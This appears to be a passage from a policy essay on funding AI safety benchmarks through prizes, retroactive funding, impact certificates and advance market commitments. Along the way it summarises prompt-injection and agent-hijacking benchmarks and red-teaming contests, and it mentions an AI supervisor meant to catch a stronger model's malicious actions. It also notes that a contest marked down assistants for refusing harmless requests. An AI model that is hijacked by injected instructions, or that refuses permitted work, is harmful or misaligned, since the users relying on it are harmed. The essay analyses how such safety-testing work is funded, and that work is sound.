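Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that Anthropic and the American and British government institutes use Cybench to evaluate models. But the benchmark soon became too easy. In 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), and no model solved a task unaided if the first human team to solve it had taken more than 11 minutes. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model solved 93% of tasks on average at the first attempt, and every task when given 30 attempts. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's agent had different tools and Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks due to technical problems and lack of time. Still, Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated ten months after Cybench won the prize.

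Some of the improvement could come from memory, because people had published solutions to the original competition tasks. Memory is unlikely to explain all of it, since Opus 4.6 also solved all the network challenges that Anthropic had built for its own use.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues wanted Cybench to "remain relevant for years to come" and planned to add tasks, but it still had 40 tasks when Anthropic declared it saturated. The Stanford group had meanwhile released a new benchmark, BountyBench. Public scores also went out of date. In April 2026 the tracking site TakeoverBench still listed 55% as the top score, though it noted that six months had passed without an update. Anyone relying on that figure would have thought that models could still improve a lot on Cybench.

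Other organisations are building replacements. The testing company Irregular released a new test of hacking skills in June 2026, and Wiz and Vals AI have been developing others, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers may now be paying for some of the work the open benchmark needed.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an AI agent in simulated settings, such as a bank account or an office inbox, and checks whether it completes the user's task and whether an attacker can hijack the agent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, a May 2026 paper, ran the benchmark on 13 models from six providers.

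AgentDojo's attacks are old, so a defence may stop them and still fail against an attacker who adapts. In the original paper, one simple defence reduced the success rate of attacks to 7.5%, but Debenedetti and colleagues warned that their attacks were relatively simple and said others should add stronger ones. The US government's AI institute did so in January 2025. Its new attacks on a Claude model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks suited to each model and defence, and finds that fixed attacks make many defences look better than they are.

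AgentDojo is open, so anyone could make these improvements without asking permission, but the prize paid for none of them. If the Center for AI Safety had held back $20,000 of each first prize until a year after the award, it could have used that money to pay the winners for some new tasks and attacks, or to hire someone else if the winners had moved on.

### Contests for finding weaknesses

Prizes have worked better for collecting attacks than for building benchmarks, because an attempt takes little effort and the organisers can often check automatically whether it worked. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and collected about 272,000 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attack. Anthropic's crowdworkers earned about $1.50 per attack in 2022. The comparison is rough, since contestants can try minor variations quickly. Still, many contestants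 evidently compete partly for fun, practice or recognition.

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unknown safety problems in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Durner, whose team won a prize, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 entries. The prize money averaged about $830 per entry. Fifteen teams, including some that had received only honourable mentions, presented their work at a closing workshop.

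OpenAI promised to publish a report and an open dataset based on the findings it had confirmed. Durner describes public write-ups rather than a combined dataset. One winning team found a weakness that also affected another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and published code and instructions for repeating its analysis. This is useful to other researchers, but separate reports are harder to use than a dataset in one format. A sponsor that wants a dataset should require entrants to submit their results in that format and set aside money to combine them.

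Judging was a hidden cost. If two experts each spent an hour on every entry, judging would take 1,200 hours and cost $180,000 at $150 an hour. OpenAI didn't have to pay all of this because judges from leading AI companies volunteered their time. A nonprofit might not find as many expert volunteers, and it might not want developers to judge a contest about their own models.

Amazon reduced the risk to entrants by combining grants with prizes. In its Nova AI Challenge, which ended in July 2025, university teams either built safe coding assistants or attacked them. Every team received $250,000 in funding and computing credits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025). Winners each received another $250,000 and runners-up $100,000. With ten teams, two winners and two runners-up, Amazon spent $2.5 million on support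 and $700,000 on prizes.

Teams in Amazon's contest could take part without savings and lose without serious financial harm. Amazon also marked down assistants that refused harmless requests, which removed an easy way to score well on safety. But Amazon had to choose the teams beforehand, as with any grant, so the contest could not reveal a talented team that nobody had heard of.

### Proposals for much larger prizes

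In 2026 several writers proposed bigger prizes, prompted by the prospect of very large donations from people who had become rich through AI companies. One idea is an AI safety version of the XPRIZE series of large technology contests, with at least $100 million. Another is for experts to price a list of desired results, some at more than $1 billion, and for donors to promise those amounts. Such prizes appeal mainly because a few people can offer a large sum without reviewing thousands of grant applications.

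Supporters of prizes often cite the first XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft and led 26 teams to spend more than $100 million. If all the teams had equal chances, each could expect to win about $385,000, but the average team spent more than ten times that. Some teams wanted to start a space business or become famous, and some were probably overconfident. Builders of an open benchmark can't sell it afterwards as easily, so a prize for one shouldn't be expected to attract ten times its value in private spending. Much of the XPRIZE spending also went on several teams solving the same problems.

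In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner but anyone can check the solution. He is therefore most optimistic about prizes for hardware that verifies how people use AI chips, which engineers can specify in detail. He also considers a prize worth billions for "solving alignment" but doubts that anyone could specify the goal. A panel of researchers could judge the entries instead, but teams might then try to please the panel.

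A prize can set a clear target and still reward the wrong thing. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that had improved its film recommendations by 10% on a set measure, but it never used the full winning system because the gain did not justify the engineering work. Goodhart's law also applies to prizes for safety scores, since entrants can raise a score without making a system safer. One reader of a 2026 proposal pointed out that AI systems may soon be able to solve well-specified problems, which would leave only the hardest-to-specify problems for prizes.

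Some of Delaney's ideas would increase the need for benchmarks. For example, he suggests a prize for building a small AI supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with at least a set reliability. To award it, the sponsor would need a trustworthy test with held-out items. Someone would have to build that test before the contest and renew it if the contest ran for several years.

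A large prize can also exclude people who cannot afford to try for it. A doctoral student with a good idea may not be able to work for two years on a 10% chance of $1 million, even if the expected payment exceeds the cost. Investors could fund the attempt in return for a share of the prize, but they would have to judge the team's chances, which is the work the sponsor hoped to avoid. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants, and paying for partial results when teams share them.

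He also argues that waiting to pay could more than double a donor's money if investments in AI do very well. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects a higher return than the team does. If both could double their money in a year, the team would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. A benchmark team with no savings might value the later payment even less.

### When the judges decide that nobody has won

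XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest to make convincing substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet, began in December 2020. It offered $7 million for first place, $2 million for second and $1 million for third. The contest combined a fixed target with a competition for the best entry, as XPRIZE's *FAQ* stated that the first prize would go to the most innovative and practical solution that met or exceeded the requirements.

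In October 2024, XPRIZE (2024) announced that the teams "came close" but none had won the grand prize. It had paid $3 million during earlier stages. It noted that the judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

Four of the six finalists in XPRIZE's "Feed the next billion" competition publicly objected to the lack of a grand prize. They understood the rules to mean that the three highest-scoring teams that passed every pass/fail test would share the $10 million. One contestant said every finalist had passed. A judge replied that none had reached the minimum score, but a contestant said the public guidelines contained no such minimum (AgFunderNews, *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*). Contestants said they had spent significant amounts of their own money and designed products to fit the criteria rather than to sell.

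The organisers had also changed the rules midway. Competing companies now had to give the main sponsor, the Abu Dhabi government body ASPIRE, 90 days to decide whether to join any new investment or licensing deal. Several companies left in early 2023, and contestants complained that the condition was unrealistic for anyone raising money from investors. The judges then had a weaker group of finalists to choose from.

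XPRIZE may have been right that no product was good enough, and a sponsor should be able to keep its money if nobody meets a real target. But teams will spend less if they are unsure of the rules. If six finalists have equal chances of winning each of the top three prizes, each team can expect to win about $1.7 million. If a team thinks there is a 40% chance that the judges will pay nobody, its expected winnings fall to $1 million. Unless the sponsor rebuilds trust, it will have to offer more in its next contest to attract the same effort.

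A prize for a safety benchmark could easily lead to similar disputes. A criterion such as "the best test of deception" leaves almost everything to the judges. With a more precise target, such as "a test on which every leading model scores below 20%", a team could cheat by including faulty items that no model can pass. Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so the sponsor would need an independent audit as well as a score.

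A more practical contest would combine grants with staged prizes. With $2 million, a sponsor could give ten teams $50,000 each to build pilots and share what they learn. It could then give the best three $300,000 each to finish their benchmarks and release them under an open licence, keeping a few test items private. The remaining $600,000 would fund a $200,000 prize for each benchmark that passed an outside audit and could still distinguish the leading models a year later. The sponsor should publish the passing scores before anyone applies, and deposit the prize money with a third party that must pay any team that reaches those scores.

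## Retroactive funding and impact certificates

A retroactive funder judges how useful finished work has been and pays accordingly, whereas the sponsor of a prize has to describe success before anyone has built anything. Vitalik Buterin, co-inventor of quadratic funding, and Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, argued for retroactive funding in 2021, saying that people find it easier to agree on what has been useful than on what will be.

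In 2022, for example, a grant panel could only have guessed how widely researchers would use Anthropic's HH dataset. By late 2024, a funder could have seen both its popularity and its faults. But even in hindsight, nobody can observe what researchers would have used if Anthropic had kept the data private.

### From builder to later funder

Suppose a team needs $200,000 to build a preference dataset. In the simplest version of retroactive funding, the team finds the money itself, releases the dataset and applies for a reward two years later. The team gets the whole reward if the funder decides the dataset was useful, and otherwise loses the $200,000.

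An impact certificate is a tradable claim on any retroactive payment a project later receives, which a team can sell to an investor to fund its work. A team might sell 80% of the claim for $200,000. It can then start work without savings, and loses nothing if the dataset fails. The investor collects 80% of any reward, or sells the certificate before the funder decides. The funder evaluates only the finished dataset and pays whoever holds the certificates.

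Investors can bear the risk more easily because they can spread it. A team with a one-in-four chance of a reward will probably get nothing, but an investor who backs 20 such teams has only a 0.3% chance of getting nothing, if the teams' outcomes are independent. Investors also have a reason to look for good teams that a grant panel would miss.

Waiting for the money has a cost, so the entry condition for prizes needs another term:

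p · V / (1 + r)^t ≥ c

As before, p is the chance of winning, V is the reward and c is the cost. The yearly cost of capital, r, is the return that a lender or investor demands, and t is the number of years until payment. With a cost of $200,000, a one-in-four chance, a two-year wait and a 15% cost of capital, the reward must be at least

$200,000 × 1.15² / 0.25 = $1,058,000

An immediate reward would only need to be $800,000, so the delay adds $258,000. If an investor pays the full cost but gets only 80% of the claim, the reward has to be about $1.32 million.

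A funder that gives $200,000 grants to four such teams spends $800,000 for one useful dataset on average. A retroactive reward of $1,058,000 is worse value unless the scheme also improves the choice of projects. If investors found teams with a one-in-three chance of success, the necessary reward would fall to about $794,000, close to the cost of grants. A retroactive funder also keeps its money for two more years, which helps if it can invest it.

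### Why the promise must be credible

Once a dataset is online, the funder can use it without paying for it. The main reason to pay is to get people to trust the funder's next promise, which is a weak reason if the funder may not run another round.

Builders and investors will allow for this. If they think there is a 60% chance that the funder will still be paying in two years, the reward in the example has to rise from $1.06 million to $1.76 million, even if the funder does intend to pay.

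A retroactive funder can't promise an exact amount for each dataset, because it judges each one's value later. It can still deposit a fixed total with a third party, as a prize sponsor would, and name the judges and the payment date. It should also promise the money in a currency that builders can spend. Optimism reserved a very large amount for retroactive rewards but took few of these steps.

### Optimism's four voting rules

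Optimism processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself. Its developers created a currency, OP, and set aside 20% of the tokens, about 859 million, to reward work that had helped the network. Optimism calls its aim "impact = profit", meaning that people should earn money in line with the benefit they bring. The programme concerns blockchain software, not AI.

In the early rounds, selected members called badgeholders voted on how to divide the money, each with the same voting power. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes how Optimism changed the rule for combining their votes each round. Each change addressed a weakness of the previous rule, though that may not have been why Optimism made it.

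| Round | How votes become money | Problem addressed | Problem left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: quadratic | Add the square roots of the votes that each person gives a project | One enthusiast can dominate | People who spread their votes thinly have more influence than people who back a few projects |
| 2: mean | Add the votes themselves | Votes count for different amounts | One extreme ballot can shift the result |
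| 3: median with a quorum | Take the middle vote above zero, and require a minimum number of voters and votes | Extreme ballots have too much influence | Tiny votes can drag the middle down |
| 4: capped median | Take the middle vote, and set a maximum and minimum award | A few projects can take too much | The cap hides how strongly voters prefer the best projects |

Briman and colleagues found that none of the four rules was strategyproof, meaning voters could sometimes get a result closer to what they wanted by voting dishonestly. Suppose two people are dividing $100,000 between datasets A and B under the mean rule. One wants A to get 75% and the other wants it to get nothing. If both vote honestly, A gets $37,500. If A's supporter votes to give it everything, A gets $50,000, which is closer to the $75,000 the supporter actually wants.

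*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined how voters can collude. Under the quadratic rule, a voter who gives 100 votes to one project adds 10 to its score. If two voters with different favourites agree to give 50 votes each to both projects, each project gets about 14.1 from the pair, 41% more than if each voter had backed only their own favourite.

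Median voting is open to a "phantom vote attack". Suppose five people give a project 10, 20, 60, 70 and 80 votes, so the median is 60. If two opponents then give it one vote each instead of none, the median falls to 20. The mean of the nonzero votes would fall less, from 48 to about 35. A quorum doesn't prevent the attack, and the opponents' votes help the project meet it.

The two papers recommend different rules. Briman and colleagues favour one that adds artificial votes and adjusts them until the medians add up to the budget. Under this rule, voters who judge the result by its total distance from their ideal division can't gain by lying. In simulations using Round 4 data, it was harder to manipulate than Optimism's rules. Its differences in fairness and accuracy from the median rules Optimism had used were often small and not statistically significant.

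Yu and colleagues, whose work the Optimism Foundation partly funded, tentatively recommend quadratic voting. They simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored each voting rule by how much an attack changed the division of money. When projects colluded, the score was about 0.25 under the quadratic rule and above 9,000 under the mean and median rules.

That gap is too large to reflect a fair comparison. A score above 9,000 means, for example, that one project out of 374 ends up with about half the money. Under the mean rule, a project's share of the money equals its share of the votes, so colluders would need about half of all votes. As printed, the formulas for attacks on the mean and median rules also shrink everyone else's votes to almost nothing, while the formula for the quadratic rule leaves those votes unchanged. The examples of vote-trading and phantom votes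 are better evidence than the scores.

A strategyproof rule also wouldn't stop favouritism, because a badgeholder who wants a friend's project to get all the money can vote that way honestly. And a voting rule can't supply knowledge the voters lack. In their simulations, Briman and colleagues measured accuracy against a common opinion they had built into the ballots, because nobody knew what the real projects were worth.

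### From votes to usage measures

Round 4 was also Optimism's first attempt to judge projects by data. Badgeholders weighted 16 measures, such as the number of users, and a formula applied each person's weights to roughly 200 projects. *Optimism Retro Funding* (Cervone, 2024) puts the programme's total awards by November 2024 at more than 50 million OP. Carl Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which supplied the data.

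The eligibility rules seem to have made some work more open. Cervone found that more than 50 teams made their code public to apply for Round 4, though he wondered whether they would keep working in public afterwards. A retroactive fund for datasets could similarly require an open licence from all applicants.

Badgeholders voted on projects again in the next two rounds. In Round 6, Open Source Observer received 88,000 OP for its reports, more than any other entry, and 36,000 OP for the data system behind them. Cervone thought the data system took much more technical work and warned that voters were rewarding what they could see. Maintainers of a safety benchmark could likewise struggle to compete with the author of a popular leaderboard.

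Season 7, which ran in the first half of 2025, had a budget of 16 million OP, split equally between applications and developer tools. Open Source Observer explains that members no longer voted on projects but chose between algorithms that calculated rewards from public data. One algorithm might favour growth, for example, and another steady use. Optimism paid the rewards monthly.

Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that builders liked regular payments and that some trusted data more than people's opinions. But when members voted on the algorithms for allocating funds, many found them too abstract and picked the one that gave their favourite projects the most money. Optimism stopped these votes after one season and left the algorithms to Open Source Observer, under the Foundation's oversight. Members could still vote on the budget.

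It is unclear how much new work the rewards caused. Between January and June 2025, users' deposits in the applications that applied for rewards rose by $800 million, or 21%. Uniswap and Morpho together gained more than $1 billion, while deposits in the rest fell by $235 million. The funded applications' share of all deposits on the network and its sister networks rose from 84% to 93%, so some of the money probably came from unfunded applications on those networks.

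The improvement in the programme's apparent return is similarly unconvincing. Optimism's revenue was 56% of the value of its rewards in the period around Round 4 and 117% in the first half of 2025. Revenue fell slightly between the two periods, but the ratio doubled because Optimism gave out fewer tokens and each was worth less.

Interviews with builders suggest that the effect of the rewards depended on a team's age. Younger teams said the rewards helped them hire people and pay for computing, while established ones mostly said they would have followed the same plans anyway. If the same is true of datasets, a retroactive fund would probably affect small teams more than NVIDIA or Meta. A funder could measure the effect properly by rewarding a random half of the teams that only just qualify and comparing what both halves do next.

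### The pause and the value of the tokens

The budget for Season 8 shows how hard it would have been to plan around Optimism's promise. On 7 July 2025, Optimism's Budget Board proposed spending 87 million OP over the following year. A week later it proposed 20 million for Season 8 alone, and its final recommendation was at most 5 million. In its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, the board attributed the cut to difficult market conditions and the lack of proof that the programme worked. One critic wanted the board to show that the rewards were a better use of the tokens than destroying them.

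In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would stop for at least 12 months while the organisation focused on business customers. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) ruled out retroactive rewards in Seasons 9 and 10 and said that the Foundation would propose other uses for some or all of the remaining tokens.

Sources disagree about the pause in Optimism's retroactive funding programme. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) states that the programme began no new rounds after Season 7, in the year from May 2025 to April 2026. It puts cumulative commitments at 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the reserve, and forecasts no rewards through April 2027.

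However, the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records that on 30 July 2025 members approved up to 1.35 million OP for applications. A parallel mission offered up to 3.65 million OP for developers' tools, according to Optimism's *S8 Retro Funding Missions* (2025). *Optimism Gov Summary* (2025) reports that 182 builders received rewards from these missions in the first month.

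The totals also suggest that Season 8 took place. The Budget Board counted 76.4 million OP in commitments on 19 June 2025, before Season 8 began. Adding Season 8's 5 million gives exactly the budget update's total of 81.4 million. That total therefore seems to include a season that the update's text leaves out, and the pause appears to have started after Season 8.

The dollar figures are harder to compare, because the price of OP changed so much:

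| Figure | Approximate price per OP |
|---|---|
| Round 3's 30 million OP, worth $53 million during the vote in late 2023 | $1.77 |
| 850 million OP, worth more than $3 billion before Round 4 | More than $3.50 |
| $1.3 billion reserved for later rounds, or about 800 million OP | $1.60 |
| 87 million OP, worth $47 million in July 2025 | $0.54 |
| 546.9 million OP, worth $49 million in August 2026 | $0.09 |

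The Round 3 figure comes from Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects* and the $3 billion figure from Unchained, both cryptocurrency news sites. Briman and colleagues give the $1.3 billion figure and report that the first four rounds paid out more than $100 million, which is plausible for roughly 50 million tokens at about $2 each. At the August 2026 price, the 81.4 million tokens committed since the programme began would be worth about $7 million, and the 777.6 million left in the reserve about $70 million.

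A builder who expected 100,000 OP in late 2023 was counting on about $177,000. The same tokens were worth about $9,000 in August 2026. Optimism could have delivered every token it promised and still left the builder unable to repay a loan.

The rules changed as well as the price. *Upcoming Retro rounds and their design* explains that Optimism moved to narrower rounds after Round 3. A team could therefore finish useful work and find that no current round covered it. The Foundation also dropped "public goods" from the programme's name. Lefteris Karapetsas, founder of the portfolio tracker Rotki, said he felt "cheated" by the change and by the Foundation's failure to consult people.

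A reserve gives little protection without a binding commitment, as a later vote showed. Optimism had set aside another 546.9 million OP to give to users. In August 2026, its token holders voted to let the Foundation spend those tokens on attracting institutions instead. *Late Vote Flips Optimism's Airdrop Pot into an Enterprise Fund* (Castro, 2026) reports that the proposal was losing until a company that helps develop Optimism's software cast 8.5 million votes in the last minutes. The vote did not cover the tokens reserved for retroactive rewards, but the Foundation had already said it would propose other uses for them too.

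### Certificates closer to AI safety

Small trials of certificates began before Optimism's programme. In 2015 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran the Impact Purchase, in which they bought certificates for good work people had already done. Buying finished work directly is simple, but it doesn't test whether investors will pay for work that hasn't started.

Impact Markets, a platform that included AI safety among its causes, set out to attract such investors. It lost its prospective retroactive funders after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Investors then had no reason to buy certificates, which are worthless if nobody will pay a reward for them.

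Manifund, the site where donors later supported Inspect Evals, tried impact certificates in 2023. In one round, entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest could sell shares in any prize they won, so a retroactive funder was already in place. In another, the blogger Scott Alexander promised $20,000 for forecasting projects that turned out well.

A promised reward of $20,000 limits what investors can sensibly spend. If it is paid after a year and investors want a 15% return, they should spend no more than about $17,400 across all the projects. At that return, an investor who buys a $2,000 certificate can expect to earn $300, which wouldn't pay for a day spent studying the project. Investors in such a small market must either study projects for fun or buy without studying them, and the scheme then loses its main advantage over grants.

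Datasets would need a much larger fund. To attract ten projects like the one in the example, each with a one-in-four chance of success, a funder would have to expect to pay about $2.6 million. US law may also restrict who can sell and buy certificates, because a certificate that people buy to make a profit may count as a security.

Ordinary donations suit software that is already in use and needs repairs within months, as Inspect Evals did. Certificates are more useful when the cost is large, the outcome is uncertain and the team has no savings.

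### What a dataset was worth

A funder that rewards past usefulness needs some way to measure it. Ethereum's funders have distributed more than $150 million through various schemes, but dwddao and colleagues still count measuring results among their main unsolved problems. Usefulness is harder to measure for open datasets than for blockchain applications, because most uses of a dataset are private, while every blockchain transaction is public.

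Downloads are easy to count but are a poor measure of how much people rely on a dataset. A laboratory whose software fetches a fresh copy 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads a year, while a laboratory that saves a copy adds only one and may rely on the dataset more. The count also misses copies downloaded from other sites. If funding depended on downloads, a dataset's makers could inflate the count with a short program that downloaded it repeatedly.

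Citations are harder to fake, but authors can cite themselves and ask friends to cite them. A paper that criticises a dataset adds as much to the count as one that relies on it. Citations also favour old datasets that researchers keep using despite known faults. And academic popularity may be a poor guide to whether a test makes products safer, since some developers rely on internal tests instead.

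In Season 7, Optimism gave developer tools credit according to the applications that relied on them, and found that weighting these links made the results much more accurate. A fund for datasets could likewise count the published models, filters and benchmarks built with each dataset, and give more weight to those that many independent people use. Cheating would be much harder, because it would require creating popular products rather than faking downloads.

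The reports that developers publish with new models are better evidence, because they show that somebody ran the test before a release. Cybench would have scored well on this measure. But because developers choose which results to publish, paying a benchmark's makers $100,000 per mention would give them a reason to build a test that made the main developers look good. They could also keep earning after the test had become too easy to be informative. The funder could give more credit for use by government institutes, and stop giving credit once the leading models all pass.

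The number of problems found is the measure closest to a safety test's purpose. A red-team collection that leads a developer to discover and fix a serious weakness is worth more than thousands of downloads. However, the developer may keep the discovery private. The collection's makers can also inflate the count by reporting 50 variants of an attack as 50 weaknesses, or by including faulty items that make safe systems appear to fail. A funder should pay only for distinct problems that someone other than the makers has confirmed, and should take their severity into account.

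Even a perfect count of a dataset's uses would not show how much difference the dataset made. Suppose one team releases a dataset that brings users $2 million in benefits, and another team would have released an equally good one six months later. The first team's contribution is six months of earlier access. A funder could interview a random sample of users about what they would have done without the dataset. This is slower than running an algorithm but much harder to game with a script.

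Builders want to know the formula in advance, and so do people who want to exploit it. One compromise is to publish the criteria and total budget at the start but let a panel set the exact weights after seeing the evidence. Builders would then have to trust the panel, so this suits a funder with a good record better than a new one.

One clear advantage of retroactive funding over prizes and most grants is that the funder can keep paying. If a benchmark earns a reward each year for its usefulness in the previous year, its makers have a reason to repair the code and replace items that have become too easy. Frequent payments also reduce the cost of delay. At 15% a year, a six-month wait adds about 7% to the necessary reward, while a two-year wait adds about 32%. The first edition would usually still need a grant or an investor, because its makers have to pay annotators before any reward arrives.

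### Prevented harm and lucky gambles

The best result of a safety test may be that no accident happens, which makes its benefit hard to observe. Suppose a red-team collection lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected $5 million in losses a year, but raises the chance of a year without an accident only from 98% to 99%. Over ten years, the chance of having no accidents rises from about 82% to about 90%, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the collection had worked.

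A funder would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often attacks succeeded before and after developers used the collection, and then estimate how much harm those attacks might have caused. Retroactive funding was supposed to avoid this kind of forecast, although the funder's forecast would be better informed than one a grant panel could make before the work began.

Rewards for success can also encourage reckless projects, because the funder pays for good outcomes and doesn't charge for bad ones. Suppose that publishing a set of powerful attacks has an even chance of bringing $2 million in benefits or causing $3 million in harm. On average, publication does $500,000 of net harm, before counting the cost of the work. But if the set costs $200,000 to make and earns $1.06 million two years later when things go well, the team can expect about $400,000 in today's money, twice its cost.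 Investors would gladly buy the certificates, since they can lose no more than they paid.

The funder can remove this incentive by basing the reward on the project's expected value when the team decided to go ahead, including the harm it might have done. In this case the expected value is negative, so the team gets no reward even if the project turns out well. The funder has to announce this rule before anyone starts, and investors have to believe that the funder will refuse to pay for a popular dataset that happened to do no damage. For records of attacks that still work, a simpler rule would be to reward only teams that had an independent reviewer approve the release before they published anything.

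## Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product that meets a set specification. A team working under an AMC knows the price per unit before it starts, whereas a team that hopes for retroactive funding has to guess what a later judge will pay. An AMC is pull funding, like a prize, but the total payment depends on how many units people buy. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries too poor to repay a drug company's research.

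### The parts of an AMC

The first AMC, launched in 2009, was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, the bacterium that is the leading cause of severe pneumonia. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, ran the scheme. Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works* describes its main parts:

| Part | Purpose | In the pneumococcal AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Define what counts as the product | A "target product profile" that a vaccine had to meet |
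| Eligible suppliers | Avoid having to pick a winner | Any manufacturer that registered and had a qualifying vaccine |
| Subsidy per unit | Repay the supplier's investment | An extra $3.50 a dose for about the first fifth of each supplier's doses |
| Price after the subsidy | Keep the product affordable | At most $3.50 a dose |
| Independent judge | Decide who qualifies | An Independent Assessment Committee |
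| Binding contract | Stop either side from backing out | Ten-year supply agreements, with the World Bank holding the donors' payments |

In the pilot, countries also paid $0.20 a dose, a small part of the price. This contribution tests demand, because donors pay nothing if a vaccine meets the specification but no country wants it even at 20 cents.

### Why suppliers fear the later bargain

Suppose a dose costs $1 to make, plus $1 for its share of the factory, and is worth $2.50 to the buyer. The factory is worth building, because $2.50 is more than $2. Once it exists, the company will accept any price above $1, since it can't get the factory money back. If the two sides equally split the $1.50 between that price and the dose's value, the company gets only 75 cents per dose towards the $1 it spent on the factory. A company that expects this won't build. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

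Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, show that a lone supplier adds capacity until

P(Q) = c + κ/β

Here P(Q) is the value to the buyer of one more dose when yearly supply is Q, c is the cost of making a dose, κ is the dose's share of the factory cost, and β is the supplier's share of the gains from bargaining. The efficient rule would be P(Q) = c + κ. With the costs above and an equal split, the company stops adding capacity when another dose is worth $3, although it should continue until one is worth $2. If the value of another dose falls steadily from $5 at the start to $2 at 150 million doses a year, the company builds capacity for 100 million doses a year instead of 150 million. If it expects only a quarter of the gains, it builds nothing.

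A promised subsidy can fix this, but a simple version fails. Suppose donors put a fixed fund in an interest-bearing account and pay out a set amount per dose until the money is gone. Kremer and colleagues prove that a monopolist then builds no more capacity than it would have without the fund, because the interest makes up for the extra time a small factory takes to collect the money.

The solution is to give each supplier a share of the fund proportional to the yearly supply it promises. In the example, at 10% interest, a $1.5 billion fund tied to a target of 150 million doses a year would be enough to make the company build capacity for all 150 million. The economists recommended this kind of design for the pneumococcal AMC, which they helped plan, because they expected only two suppliers at first.

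### The pneumococcal vaccine

Donors committed $1.5 billion: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from Britain, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation. The early proposals had mainly targeted malaria. Christopher Snyder, one of the three economists, explains in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that a malaria vaccine was so difficult to develop that even a well-designed AMC would probably not have produced one. Improved pneumococcal vaccines, by contrast, were already in late trials.

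A manufacturer that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the 200 million target, earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It received this money as an extra $3.50 per dose on roughly its first 107 million doses, out of 500 million over ten years. Gavi paid most of the ordinary price from its other funds, spending $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the size of the AMC.

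Pfizer and GSK signed the first contracts in 2010. Purchases rose from 7 million doses that year to 161 million in 2019, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports another 139 million in 2020, which brought the total to about 1.16 billion.

The Serum Institute of India joined in June 2020 with a vaccine at $2 a dose and qualified for $75 million. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that the donors withdrew the rest of the fund two days after the institute signed. About $177.5 million went to COVID-19 vaccines instead, according to Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 billion pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. The AMC was due to close that year anyway, and existing contracts continued, but a company developing a fourth vaccine had no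 claim on the money because the binding promise covered only companies with signed contracts.

### How much the AMC caused

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) credits the vaccines with saving an estimated 700,000 lives. This is an estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented, not how many more people would have died without the AMC. Gavi forecast that vaccination would prevent a similar number of deaths by 2020.

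The pneumococcal AMC did little to advance vaccine research. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* notes that two vaccines meeting the specification were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease. A final evaluation for Gavi, which drew on interviews with 71 experts, found no evidence that the AMC sped up new vaccines already in development. It found that manufacturers did expand supply and develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs.

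To estimate the effect on supply, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in 73 lower-income countries by global coverage. The lower-income countries caught up with global coverage almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

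By the end of 2018, about 184 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine with Gavi's support. If deaths prevented rise in proportion to the number of children immunised, then by this comparison the AMC would account for very roughly 250,000 of the 700,000 lives saved.

This conclusion relies too heavily on a comparison with one other vaccine, chosen by people who had helped design the AMC. They explain why they rejected the alternatives and acknowledge that there is no valid way to know what would have happened without the AMC. Their ratio would also rise if countries outside the scheme adopted the vaccine slowly, which is plausible because lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose. The final evaluation used two further vaccines as comparisons and concluded that the AMC probably raised coverage, although demand might have been high without it.

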